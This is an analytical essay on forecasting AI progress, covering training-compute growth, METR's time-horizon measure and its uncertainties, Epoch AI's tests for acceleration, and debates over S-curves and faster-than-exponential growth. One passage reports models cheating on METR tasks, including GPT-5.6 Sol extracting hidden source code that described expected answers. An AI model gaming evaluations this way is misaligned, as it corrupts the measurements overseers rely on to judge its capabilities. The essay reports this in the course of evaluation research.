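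By January 2022, continuing the trend looked implausibly expensive. At about $450 per petaflop/s-day, the price that Lohn and Musser calculated for Google's chips, the trend line implied that a training run at the end of 2021 would cost over $450 million. By May 2023 a single run would cost $13 billion, as much as the whole search for the Higgs boson, and by June 2026 it would cost more than the GDP of the United States. Even if the compute that a dollar buys doubled every two years, the June 2026 date would move only to May 2027. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest, if it hadn't already.

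But these calculations give only the latest possible date, and growth slowed well before spending came near Carey's limit. GPT-3 cost $4.6 million to train by one estimate, less than Carey's figure for AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that until about 2018 developers were running small experiments compared with the computing power available, so they could grow quickly by using more of it. This fits OpenAI's account, in which most results used one to eight graphics chips in 2012–2014 and large ones used 10 to 100 in 2014–2016. Beyond about 1e22 FLOP, developers needed large dedicated clusters, which take longer to build.

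Language models later went through the same change. A single line fitted to the ten largest language models shows training compute growing about 10x a year from 2017 to 2024, but Epoch AI found that growth slowed to about 5x a year around 2020, once these models had caught up with the rest of the field. Sevilla and colleagues suggest other possible causes for the slowdown among large models, including the chip shortage of 2020–2022, the difficulty of running thousands of chips together, and large models that companies kept secret.

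The warnings about the 3.4-month doubling were right, but they didn't establish what growth rate would follow. A later paper, CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI*, reported that demand for the largest models seemed to be slowing. Companies' spending on computing since then suggests otherwise.

### The record since GPT-4

The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, which used about 5e26 FLOP. That is 25 times the compute of GPT-4, released 28 months earlier, which works out to growth of 4x a year. A forecast that started from GPT-4 and assumed growth of 5x a year would have been 1.7 times the actual figure.

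The best-performing models have not kept up with this trend. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, whereas growth of 5x a year would have multiplied it by 56. Each earlier GPT was roughly 100 times larger than the last, and GPT-5 would have needed 1e27 FLOP to continue that pattern, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?* on the AI news site Transformer. GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5.

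Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI found a way to improve its models with less compute. Developers first *pre-train* a model on a huge amount of text, then *post-train* it for particular skills. From about September 2024, they used new post-training methods to teach models to reason through problems step by step. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these methods let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training. Applying them to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more time and experiments than OpenAI could manage with competitors close behind.

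These figures cover only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on all research compute, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more total compute to develop than GPT-4.5. Training compute is also becoming harder to define. If a large model generates the training data for a smaller one, it's unclear whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the larger one.

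Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5, partly because post-training compute was growing too fast to remain a small share of the total for long. GPT-6 has since come out, but the closed frontier models of 2026 lack the public compute estimates needed to check this. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) reports limited data on closed frontier models from after early 2025. The current figure of 5x a year is therefore weak evidence about the latest models.

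### Splitting the trend into its inputs

A fitted exponential curve has no upper limit, however well it matches the past. Forecasters can find a limit by splitting the growth into its causes and asking how long each can continue.

The first way to split the growth in compute is into spending and chip performance per dollar. Epoch AI reports that training costs are growing 3.5x a year and that AI chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49x a year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives 5.2x, close to the 5x growth in compute. On a log scale, spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4x a year since 2016, with an interval of 2.0x to 3.1x.

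Training Grok 4 cost around $500 million. If costs keep rising by 3.5x a year, a single run will cost $5 billion in 2027, $50 billion in 2029 and $1 trillion in 2031. Once spending on a run stops growing, compute can grow only as fast as chips improve, and its doubling time lengthens from about five months to 1.7 years.

Nobody knows the most that a company would spend on one training run, but raising the assumed limit tenfold delays the forecast slowdown by only 1.8 years. Carey's $20 billion seems less extreme now than in 2018, since Brockman has testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, though that sum covers all its research and products.

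A second way to split the growth is by hardware and time. Epoch AI estimated how much each factor had contributed since 2018.

| Factor | Growth per year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 41% |
| Length of the training run | 1.53x | 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41x | 27% |

The product is 3.6x, slightly below the 4.2x that Epoch AI measured directly, because many models lack data on one factor or another.

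The length of a training run has the clearest limit. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* describes runs much longer than a year as unlikely under current conditions. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, compute growth would fall from 4.8x a year to around 3x. To avoid that, developers would have to expand their clusters faster or, as some already do, train one model across several clusters.

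### What planned investment and power supply imply

OpenAI has disclosed that the power capacity of its data centres grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. Epoch AI converts this into the equivalent of about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Computing power grew by about 4x a year while power capacity roughly tripled each year, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

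OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts. If that means 12, power would grow 2.5x a year. With the same efficiency gains, compute would grow a little over 3x a year.

A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so sites under construction give forecasters an early sign of future compute, much as COVID-19 cases gave an early sign of deaths. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, and Meta's Hyperion should reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. But projects can be late, and a company may use the capacity to serve customers instead of training a larger model.

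The supply of chips is growing more slowly than the leading developers' use of them. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen by about 2.5x a year since 2024, and that the total in use tripled in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic had roughly 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of that year, and they can grow faster than the total for a while by taking a larger share. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies that together start with 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples will hold about 80% within five years. After that they can't grow much faster than the total.

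Capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Once the leading developers can no longer take a larger share of total compute, the industry would have to more than double that spending every year to keep their compute growing by 4x a year, even with better chips. Just doubling it each year would take it from $1 trillion in 2027 to $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

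*Trends in AI* nevertheless forecasts that the present trends in training compute, costs and power will continue through 2030. The two views are compatible if developers keep gaining share until about then, or devote more of their compute to their largest runs. But planned capacity supports growth of 3x to 4x a year through 2027 better than it supports 5x a year to the end of the decade. If investment keeps growing at about its current 70% a year, compute growth of 2x to 3x a year seems more likely once the leading developers can no longer gain share or shift more compute to their largest runs. Capability might then improve more slowly, but compute would still grow even if investment levelled off, because companies would keep adding chips and each generation would be better than the last.

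## How fast AI capability is growing, by start date and by measure

AI capability is harder to forecast than training compute, partly because it has no natural unit such as FLOP. The best-known measure is the *time horizon*, developed by the research nonprofit METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In January 2026, METR's estimates gave a doubling time of about six and a half months for the data since 2019, but only three months for the data since 2024.

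### How METR estimates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, set out the method, which has four steps:

1. Time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks range from picking the file most likely to contain a password, which takes seconds, to speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, which takes about eight hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If there are no usable times, a researcher estimates the length.
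2. Have the AI model attempt each task several times, and let a program score the attempts.
3. Fit a curve that relates the model's success rate to task length. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.
4. Make an exponential fit to the horizons of record-setting models by release date, which gives the doubling time.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the equation for the curve in step 3:

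success rate = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (ln h − ln t)))

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. The 80% horizon is then h / 4^(1/β).

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of 12.0 hours and an 80% horizon of 70 minutes, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page that reproduces values from METR's data file. These horizons imply a shallow curve, with a β of about 0.6 and predicted success rates of 60% on six-hour tasks, 50% on twelve-hour tasks and 40% on 24-hour tasks. A model that did ten percentage points better on long tasks would therefore have about twice the horizon.

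The horizon measures how difficult a task is, and AI models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. It also depends on the kind of task and on which people are timed. In a January 2026 note on the method's limitations, METR reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer visually. When Kwa and colleagues timed repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained it.

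These differences make it hard to interpret any single horizon, but they don't necessarily affect the growth rate. If every task length were overestimated by the same factor, the line would move up on the logarithmic scale but keep the same slope. If that factor varied with task length, the slope would change.

### One record, three growth rates

In January 2026 METR released a larger set of tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1, and published doubling times for three starting dates. The table projects each rate forward from Claude Opus 4.5, a November 2025 model with a horizon of 320 minutes. The last column shows when the horizon would reach 167 hours, about one month of human work.

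| Data used | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon in November 2026 | Date of a one-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6x | 19 hours | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9x | 37 hours | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 17x | 93 hours | February 2027 |

The forecasts for one year ahead use the same method and start from the same model, but they differ by a factor of almost five because their slopes include different amounts of old data. Choosing between them means weighing outdated data against noise. METR gives an interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023, but none for the doubling time since 2024.

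The forecast date also depends on the starting level. Kwa and colleagues extended the long-run trend and expected a one-month horizon between late 2028 and early 2031. Starting from Opus 4.5 instead brings the date forward to July 2028, even at the slowest of the three rates.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a forecast that required choosing between these rates. In mid-January 2026 she reasoned that the long-run trend would bring the horizon to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Because growth might have become faster, she raised her central forecast to 24 hours, with a range from 15 to 40. This still implies a doubling about every six months, so she gave the possible speed-up little weight. By early March the record was already about 12 hours. Reaching 24 hours would then have taken only one more doubling in the rest of the year, and she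 called her forecast much too conservative.

### Backtests of the three rates

Claude Opus 4.6, the model that overtook her forecast, came out 73 days after Opus 4.5. Starting from 320 minutes, the three rates give horizons of 6.9, 7.9 and 9.4 hours for that date. METR measured 12 hours, so all three forecasts were too low, and the fastest rate came closest.

However, this comparison mixes two versions of METR's calculations. Until 3 March 2026, METR's program penalised steep curves when fitting success rates, which made every curve slightly too shallow and overstated the 50% horizons of the strongest models. Correcting the mistake lowered recent estimates by up to 20%. The estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from 14.5 to 12.0 hours, and METR's current figure for Opus 4.5 is 4.9 hours, down from 5.3. The table only compares figures from the same version.

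| Doubling time | Forecast from the January value | Forecast from the current value |
|---|---|---|
| 196.5 days | 6.9 hours | 6.3 hours |
| 130.8 days | 7.9 hours | 7.2 hours |
| 88.6 days | 9.4 hours | 8.7 hours |
| Measured horizon | 14.5 hours | 12.0 hours |

The ranking is the same in both columns, but it proves very little. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours, so it contains all six forecasts. METR also tested how far the 12 hours depends on reasonable choices in the analysis:

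- Using only the tasks that METR has kept private lowers the horizon to 7.2 hours.
- Replacing the curve with other plausible shapes lowers it by up to 35%.
- Correcting for errors in the task lengths might lower it by about 30%, though METR can't rule out anything from 0% to 60%.
- Treating every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success lowers it to 9 hours. This is odd, because the altered data show a better model. Without failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve becomes steeper and crosses 50% sooner.

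The result on the private tasks exactly matches the forecast from applying the 131-day rate to the current value for Opus 4.5, although that starting value would also change slightly if it were measured on the private tasks. The difference between 7.2 and 12 hours comes almost entirely from a few public tasks in machine learning research. On four of them, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0% to 50% of its attempts and Opus 4.6 in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR considers the scores legitimate.

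The result also depends on which company happened to release a model. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in the same month as Opus 4.6, has a horizon of 6.4 hours, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in March, has one of 5.7 hours. If Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 a few months later, the record in March would have been close to the slowest forecast. Extending the growth between the two Claude models, a doubling every 57 days, would have given a forecast of over 1,000 hours for February 2027.

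A test over a longer period gives better evidence against the slowest rate. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues reported a doubling time of seven months and noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. At seven months per doubling, the horizon would have grown 2.4-fold over the next nine months. In January 2026, METR put the actual growth at about sixfold. Most of this large gap lies in a range where METR had more tasks than it has at 12 hours.

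METR's estimate of the growth rate since 2023 has changed little. In January, METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days. After adding newer models and correcting a mistake, it now estimates 129 days, with an interval of 104 to 158. However, it has not been able to measure the strongest recent models reliably.

### How the choice of tasks changes the rate

Changing the tasks can change the measured growth rate even when the models stay the same. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. The estimated doubling time of the horizon since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, and the estimate since 2024 fell from 109 to 89. At the rates estimated since 2023, the horizon would grow 4.6-fold in a year with the old task set and 6.9-fold with the new one.

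Most of the change came from revised estimates at the two ends of the post-2023 record. METR's estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, probably because METR had no new estimates for the three oldest models and because GPT-4 is closer to the middle of that longer record.

METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The new tasks give narrower intervals for recent models, so the new rate is probably the better estimate. But METR had no strict rule for selecting tasks, and another reasonable selection could have given a different rate.

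The choice of tasks can reverse the result of a backtest. In August 2025, the AI researcher ryan_greenblatt estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was about 135 days for 2025 and 210 days for the longer record. The table extends both rates from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, which came out 109 days later.

| | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, measured | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
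| Opus 4.5, forecast at 210 days per doubling | 198 minutes | 307 minutes |
| Opus 4.5, forecast at 135 days per doubling | 241 minutes | 374 minutes |
| Opus 4.5, measured | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

With the old tasks, the recent rate gave the better forecast, though both forecasts were too low. With the new tasks, the long-run rate was almost exactly right, even though measured growth since 2023 is faster with these tasks. At least for forecasts a few months ahead, errors in measuring the models can be larger than the difference between the methods.

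One reason is that a few tasks carry a lot of weight. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, a range that contained only 14 tasks. The lengths of the longest tasks are also mostly guesses, because METR had successfully timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks it rated at eight hours or more.

If METR overestimates the length of long tasks, growth will look faster as models start to complete them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025, and Opus 4.5 had one of 320 minutes nine months later, which implies a doubling every 113 days. If Opus 4.5's true horizon were 240 minutes, the doubling time would be 137 days. METR raises the possibility of such overestimates in its note, crediting Tom Cunningham, and accepts that it could be misjudging how much growth sped up in 2025.

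*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) suggests that other errors in the human times matter less for the growth rate. This reanalysis allowed for failed human attempts, tasks with only a few timed attempts and estimated task lengths, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But counting failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned stronger people to harder tasks, which could change the doubling time.

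### The limit of the task suite

METR has few tasks long enough to measure current horizons. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, and none takes over 30. A few weeks after the new suite's release, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called it nearly saturated. Since May 2026, METR's page of published estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

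The notice appeared with the result for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR's data file lists its horizon as 17.4 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55.1. Extending the three rates from Opus 4.5 gives about 8, 10 and 14 hours for that date, so all three were too low again. These two misses are weaker evidence for a higher growth rate than two misses in the same direction would normally be, because both measurements come from the top of the range, where the same few tasks and estimated task lengths could have inflated them both.

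Cheating makes the estimates even less certain. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a fault in the test or uses a method the task forbids. For tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. On one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

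METR estimates GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at about 11 hours if attempts that involve cheating count as failures, 71 hours if they are left out, and over 270 hours if they count as successes. Compared with Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February, these estimates imply no growth, a doubling every eight weeks, or a doubling every month, respectively. METR considers none of these estimates robust.

METR has since moved towards other tests. In September 2026 it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a competition to train a small language model quickly and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments (METR, 2026). On 20 November it published a broader update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title also includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

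METR's November update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments.

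The longer tasks should raise the limit of what METR can measure. They could also change the measured growth rate, as the January tasks did, so a difference between old and new doubling times won't by itself show that progress has sped up or slowed down.

### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Comparing doubling times from different starting dates is an informal way to look for acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, tested for it directly on four measures:

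- The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model.
- The logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon.
- An index that Epoch AI built from several mathematics benchmarks.
- An index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark on which models get five attempts to submit working code and have no access to external tools.

The two indices that Epoch AI built for the study use a curve like METR's, but estimate each question's difficulty from the benchmark results instead of from human times. The chance that a model answers a question correctly depends on a × (θ − b), where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. This allows comparisons between models that took different tests, as long as the tests overlap enough.

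Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. In the table, y is the score, t is the number of years since the first observation, and the other letters are numbers that the fit determines.

| Curve | Formula | Pattern of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | Different level and slope for each group |
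| Line with at most one bend | Bend only if the data support it | Constant, or one break |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Slope rises steadily |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Acceleration set by p |
| Exponential | y = a + b exp(ct) | Slope grows by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Score becomes infinite at time t₀ |

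The time horizon is expressed as a logarithm, so a single straight line means it is growing exponentially, and the curves that bend upwards mean it is growing faster than exponentially.

A more flexible curve will usually fit past data better, so Epoch AI judged the curves by backtests, moving the cut-off date forward one observation at a time. The earliest cut-off was January 2024 for the time horizon, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. Epoch AI had decided in advance to use the average error over the six months after each cut-off as its main test.

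Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways. One version used only models that set a new record, another used the main numbered releases from three large companies, and two used daily values of the record so that frequent releases would not look like faster progress. To test how robust each ranking was, Epoch AI dropped single observations or blocks of daily values and checked whether the winner changed.

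The reasoning split did best overall on the ECI, the time horizon and mathematics. Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others. A single line did best on WeirdML. The broad conclusions held for all four ways of preparing the data.

### How strong the evidence for acceleration is

The study makes a good case that progress on three of the measures was faster after 2024 than a single line through the data since 2023 would suggest, but it doesn't establish how much faster. On each measure, several other curves that bend upwards did about as well as the reasoning split, and Epoch AI says it can't determine a precise growth rate. These curves can give similar forecasts for six months ahead but very different ones for three years ahead, by which time a hyperbolic curve might already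 have reached infinity.

There is little data. Epoch AI chose the first cut-offs to leave each curve at least four or five observations, while the reasoning split alone has four numbers to estimate. The first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so data ending before then can't be used to fit the second line. The split could gain its advantage only at later cut-offs. Because the six-month periods after those cut-offs overlap and the three measures score many of the same models, the result is closer to one well-documented episode than to three independent confirmations.

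Epoch AI also knew in 2026 that reasoning models had done unusually well. The curves in the test were fitted without later scores, but Epoch AI chose to divide the models this way in hindsight. A forecaster in early 2024 would not have known that this division was coming, or that it would matter more than, for example, the difference between large and small models. The line with at most one bend is a fairer guide to what someone could have done at the time, because any bend in it is estimated from the data. Epoch AI acknowledges that the division isn't clean, since developers also began to use more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer over the same few months.

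The three measures that sped up mostly test programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check whether an answer is right. Developers can train models directly on such tasks, so progress elsewhere may have been slower. WeirdML also tests programming but showed no clear speed-up. Epoch AI suggests this is because training has not focused on tasks that allow so few attempts and no tools. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a speed-up.

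If the reasoning split is right, it also changes how to read the 89-day doubling time, because a one-off jump in level raises the slope of a line fitted through it. Suppose the horizon doubles every 150 days, and a one-off doubling happens in the middle of a 700-day record. The ordinary growth amounts to 4.7 doublings. In a least-squares fit, growth in the middle of the record has one and a half times the average weight, so the jump adds as much to the slope as 1.5 doublings of ordinary growth. The fitted line then has a doubling time of 113 days, and a forecaster who extended it would in effect expect more such jumps.

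METR's record since 2024 runs from before the first reasoning models to November 2025, so its slope probably includes some of this effect. The same ambiguity has come up with newer models. Discussing METR's later study of Anthropic in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi accepts that public models alone could fit a single step up at Claude Mythos with no change in the rate, but argues that unreleased models point to acceleration.

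### The current trend in the ECI

The ECI has no natural zero, so its growth should be given in points per year, not as a percentage. Epoch AI puts the trend since late 2024 at 14 points a year. OpenAI measured growth of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on an internal version of the index, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, 2026).

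The two rates give forecasts only 2.4 points apart after a year. For comparison, Epoch AI's study put Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. The higher rate might reflect a slight recent speed-up, but it could also come from OpenAI's version of the index. On this measure, a forecaster who starts in late 2024 and one who starts in August 2025 would expect similar progress over the next year.

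The ECI and the time horizon use scales too different to show directly which measure is more stable. A constant yearly gain in ECI points could accompany exponential or faster growth in the time horizon, depending on how the two measures relate. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has equal-sized units. Nobody has shown that ten ECI points, or one doubling of the time horizon, represents the same improvement at every level, in the way that one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at any temperature.

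Measured growth also depends on whether the measure is success rate or time horizon. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the success rate of the company's agents on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. The success rate doubled, but on a METR-style curve as shallow as that of Opus 4.6, the same rise would correspond to a time horizon almost six times as long.

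If Lewis is right, there is no definite answer to whether AI capability in general is accelerating, because stretching or squeezing the scale can turn a straight line into a curve. Forecasters can still predict a particular measure, because they can check their errors on that measure's own scale. But if they find that the time horizon is growing faster than exponentially, that finding is about performance on METR's tasks, and they need further evidence before applying it to anything else.

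## Whether the faster rate of AI progress will last

Both METR's time horizon and the ECI suggest that AI capability has grown faster since 2024 than before. The faster rate could continue, fall back to the old one, rise further, or decline towards zero as capability approaches a ceiling. Each forecast depends on a different explanation for the speedup, and for the next year or so it will be hard to distinguish these explanations using the data alone.

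### The recent rate continues

Progress in AI has several sources, and so far developers have found a new one whenever an old one weakened. When larger pre-training runs became slow and expensive, they turned to *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that led to success. If they keep finding new sources, progress can stay steady even though no single source lasts. Planned data centres would also allow compute to grow 3x to 4x a year through 2027.

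The best evidence for this view is that METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 barely changed during 2026, and that the ECI has risen steadily since late 2024.

The main objection to extending the fitted trend is that it may include a one-off jump from the first reasoning models. If it does, extending it assumes that another jump of similar size will come soon enough to sustain the fitted rate.

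### Reinforcement learning and a return to the old rate

Reinforcement learning used very little compute at first, so developers could increase that compute much faster than their total. Suppose reinforcement learning starts at 1% of the compute in a training run and reaches 50% two years later, while the total grows 4x a year. Its compute then grows 800-fold, or about 28x a year. After that, its share can at most double, so its compute soon grows no faster than the total. If progress from reinforcement learning depends on the logarithm of its compute, that progress slows by more than half, even if the total keeps growing 4x a year.

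If growth returned to its old rate, the gains already made would remain. If the time horizon doubles every three and a half months for two years, it ends up about 11 times longer than if it had doubled every seven months, and that ratio stays the same once growth returns to the old rate. A forecaster who expects a slowdown should therefore use the old rate but start from the latest observation.

Growth in total compute could slow too. Whitfill and colleagues found that compute and time horizons had historically grown at similar rates, about 3x to 4x a year. If the two keep moving together, a fall in compute growth from 4x to 2x a year would lengthen the horizon's doubling time from about six and a half months to thirteen. But the similar rates don't prove that one causes the other. Any two steady trends move together, and time horizons began growing faster after 2024 without a matching rise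 in compute growth.

The mechanism is sound, because no input can outgrow the total forever. It is less clear when it will take effect, or whether developers will have found something else to scale up by then. By autumn 2026 there was little sign that growth was slowing. The record-setting models that METR measured in February and spring scored above all three of its trends, although those measurements are very uncertain.

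### The S-curve forecast

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data are just as compatible with a plateau. They fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 record-setting models released up to November 2025. The curve's inflection point, after which the horizon grows by fewer minutes each month, was 6 June 2025.

They also propose a model with two parts:

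time horizon = constant × base capability × (1 + second constant × reasoning capability)

Ge and colleagues count reasoning capability only for models trained to reason. In their preferred version, base capability and reasoning capability both follow S-curves. They estimate that base capability passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning capability would do so in June 2026. If so, rapid gains in reasoning would have hidden the slowdown in base models.

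Multiplying S-curves can produce nearly exponential growth for a long time. Suppose capability is the product of three technologies, each growing at a rate of 1 until it levels off. The product first grows at a rate of 3, and the rate falls by 1 each time a technology levels off, until it reaches zero. Ge and colleagues prove a general version of this result. To keep the growth rate up, developers have to add new technologies as the old ones mature.

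The statistical evidence for the curve is weaker than it looks. The logistic curve typically misses by about 5 minutes and METR's exponential by about 18 (mean squared errors of 27 and 340). But Ge and colleagues fitted their curve to minimise errors in minutes, while METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the time horizon. Errors in minutes depend almost entirely on the latest few models, since the earliest had horizons of seconds. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't like for like. They also scored the curves on the same data they used to fit them. They call continued exponential growth plausible and present their work as showing that such forecasts are fragile.

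Measured horizons soon exceeded the simple curve's ceiling. A logistic curve is halfway to its ceiling at its inflection point, and the fitted inflection point came two months before the release of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 138 minutes on the study's tasks. The ceiling therefore can't be much above four and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in the same month as the paper, has a horizon of 12 hours, and the lower end of its confidence interval is 5.3 hours. The two-part model levels off later and stays close to METR's original trend, which doubles every seven months, until July 2026, but by then that trend had fallen well behind the measurements.

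### Dating the bend

In his reply, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander accepts that every exponential trend must eventually bend but argues that this is little help in predicting when. He gives two examples of forecasters who repeatedly predicted a bend too early. The United Nations kept projecting that falling birth rates would level off, and official energy forecasters kept predicting that the growth of solar power would stop.

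The best way to date a bend, Alexander argues, is to understand the process behind the trend. Where that isn't possible, he suggests *Lindy's law*, a rule of thumb under which a trend has an even chance of lasting as long again as it has lasted already. With the distribution he assumes, a trend that has lasted T years has the following chance of ending within the next t years:

chance of ending = t / (T + t)

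Alexander dates the AI trend from 2019, so T is seven years. The trend therefore has a 12.5% chance of ending within one year and a 2/9, or 22%, chance of ending within two.

These numbers depend heavily on the start date. The faster growth that began in early 2024 had lasted almost three years by November 2026, which gives it about a one-in-four chance of ending within a year. For a speed-up that began in October 2025, the chance is about one in two. Lindy's law therefore supports the long-run trend more strongly than it does the latest rate.

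Alexander's examples are also one-sided, because they leave out cases where growth stopped sooner than forecasters expected. In the pandemic, forecasters often predicted a further rise in cases just as a wave was about to peak. His argument is a good answer to anyone who expects a slowdown now just because a ceiling exists, but it gives no reason to rule out a slowdown.

### Faster-than-exponential growth

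Growth is faster than exponential if the growth rate itself rises, so that each doubling takes less time than the last. Suppose that the first doubling takes six months and that each later one takes 10% less time. The second takes 5.4 months, the third 4.9, and so on. The total time for n doublings is

6 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 60 × (1 − 0.9^n) months

The doublings take no more than 60 months in total, however many there are. The curve therefore doubles infinitely many times within five years and reaches infinity at the end of that period.

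An infinite time horizon is less extreme than an infinite population or economy. It means that the model succeeds at least half the time on tasks of any length, not that it is infinitely capable.

There are two main arguments for expecting such a curve. One is that AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The other is that doubling the length of a task may require fewer new skills when the task is already long. Someone who can manage a one-month project can probably manage a two-month one, but going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks might require learning to plan. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, uses both ideas in its forecasting models.

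The table compares several rates of shortening. In each case, the first doubling takes six months.

| Each doubling shorter by | Growth after one year | Growth after three years | Curve reaches infinity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0x | 64x | never |
| 5% | 4.2x | 124x | 10 years |
| 10% | 4.3x | 415x | 5 years |
| 15% | 4.6x | 18,400x | 3 years 4 months |

After one year, the highest forecast is only 14% above the lowest. METR's interval for a single strong model can span a factor of ten, so a year of data could not distinguish between these curves. After three years, the highest forecast is almost 300 times the lowest.

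Critics of the AI Futures models object that this assumed shape largely determines the forecast date, whatever the data show, and that current capability hardly affects it. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, a thousandfold increase takes 39 months. If today's models were a million times less capable, reaching the same target would take only 18 months longer. With a constant doubling time of six months, it would take ten years longer.

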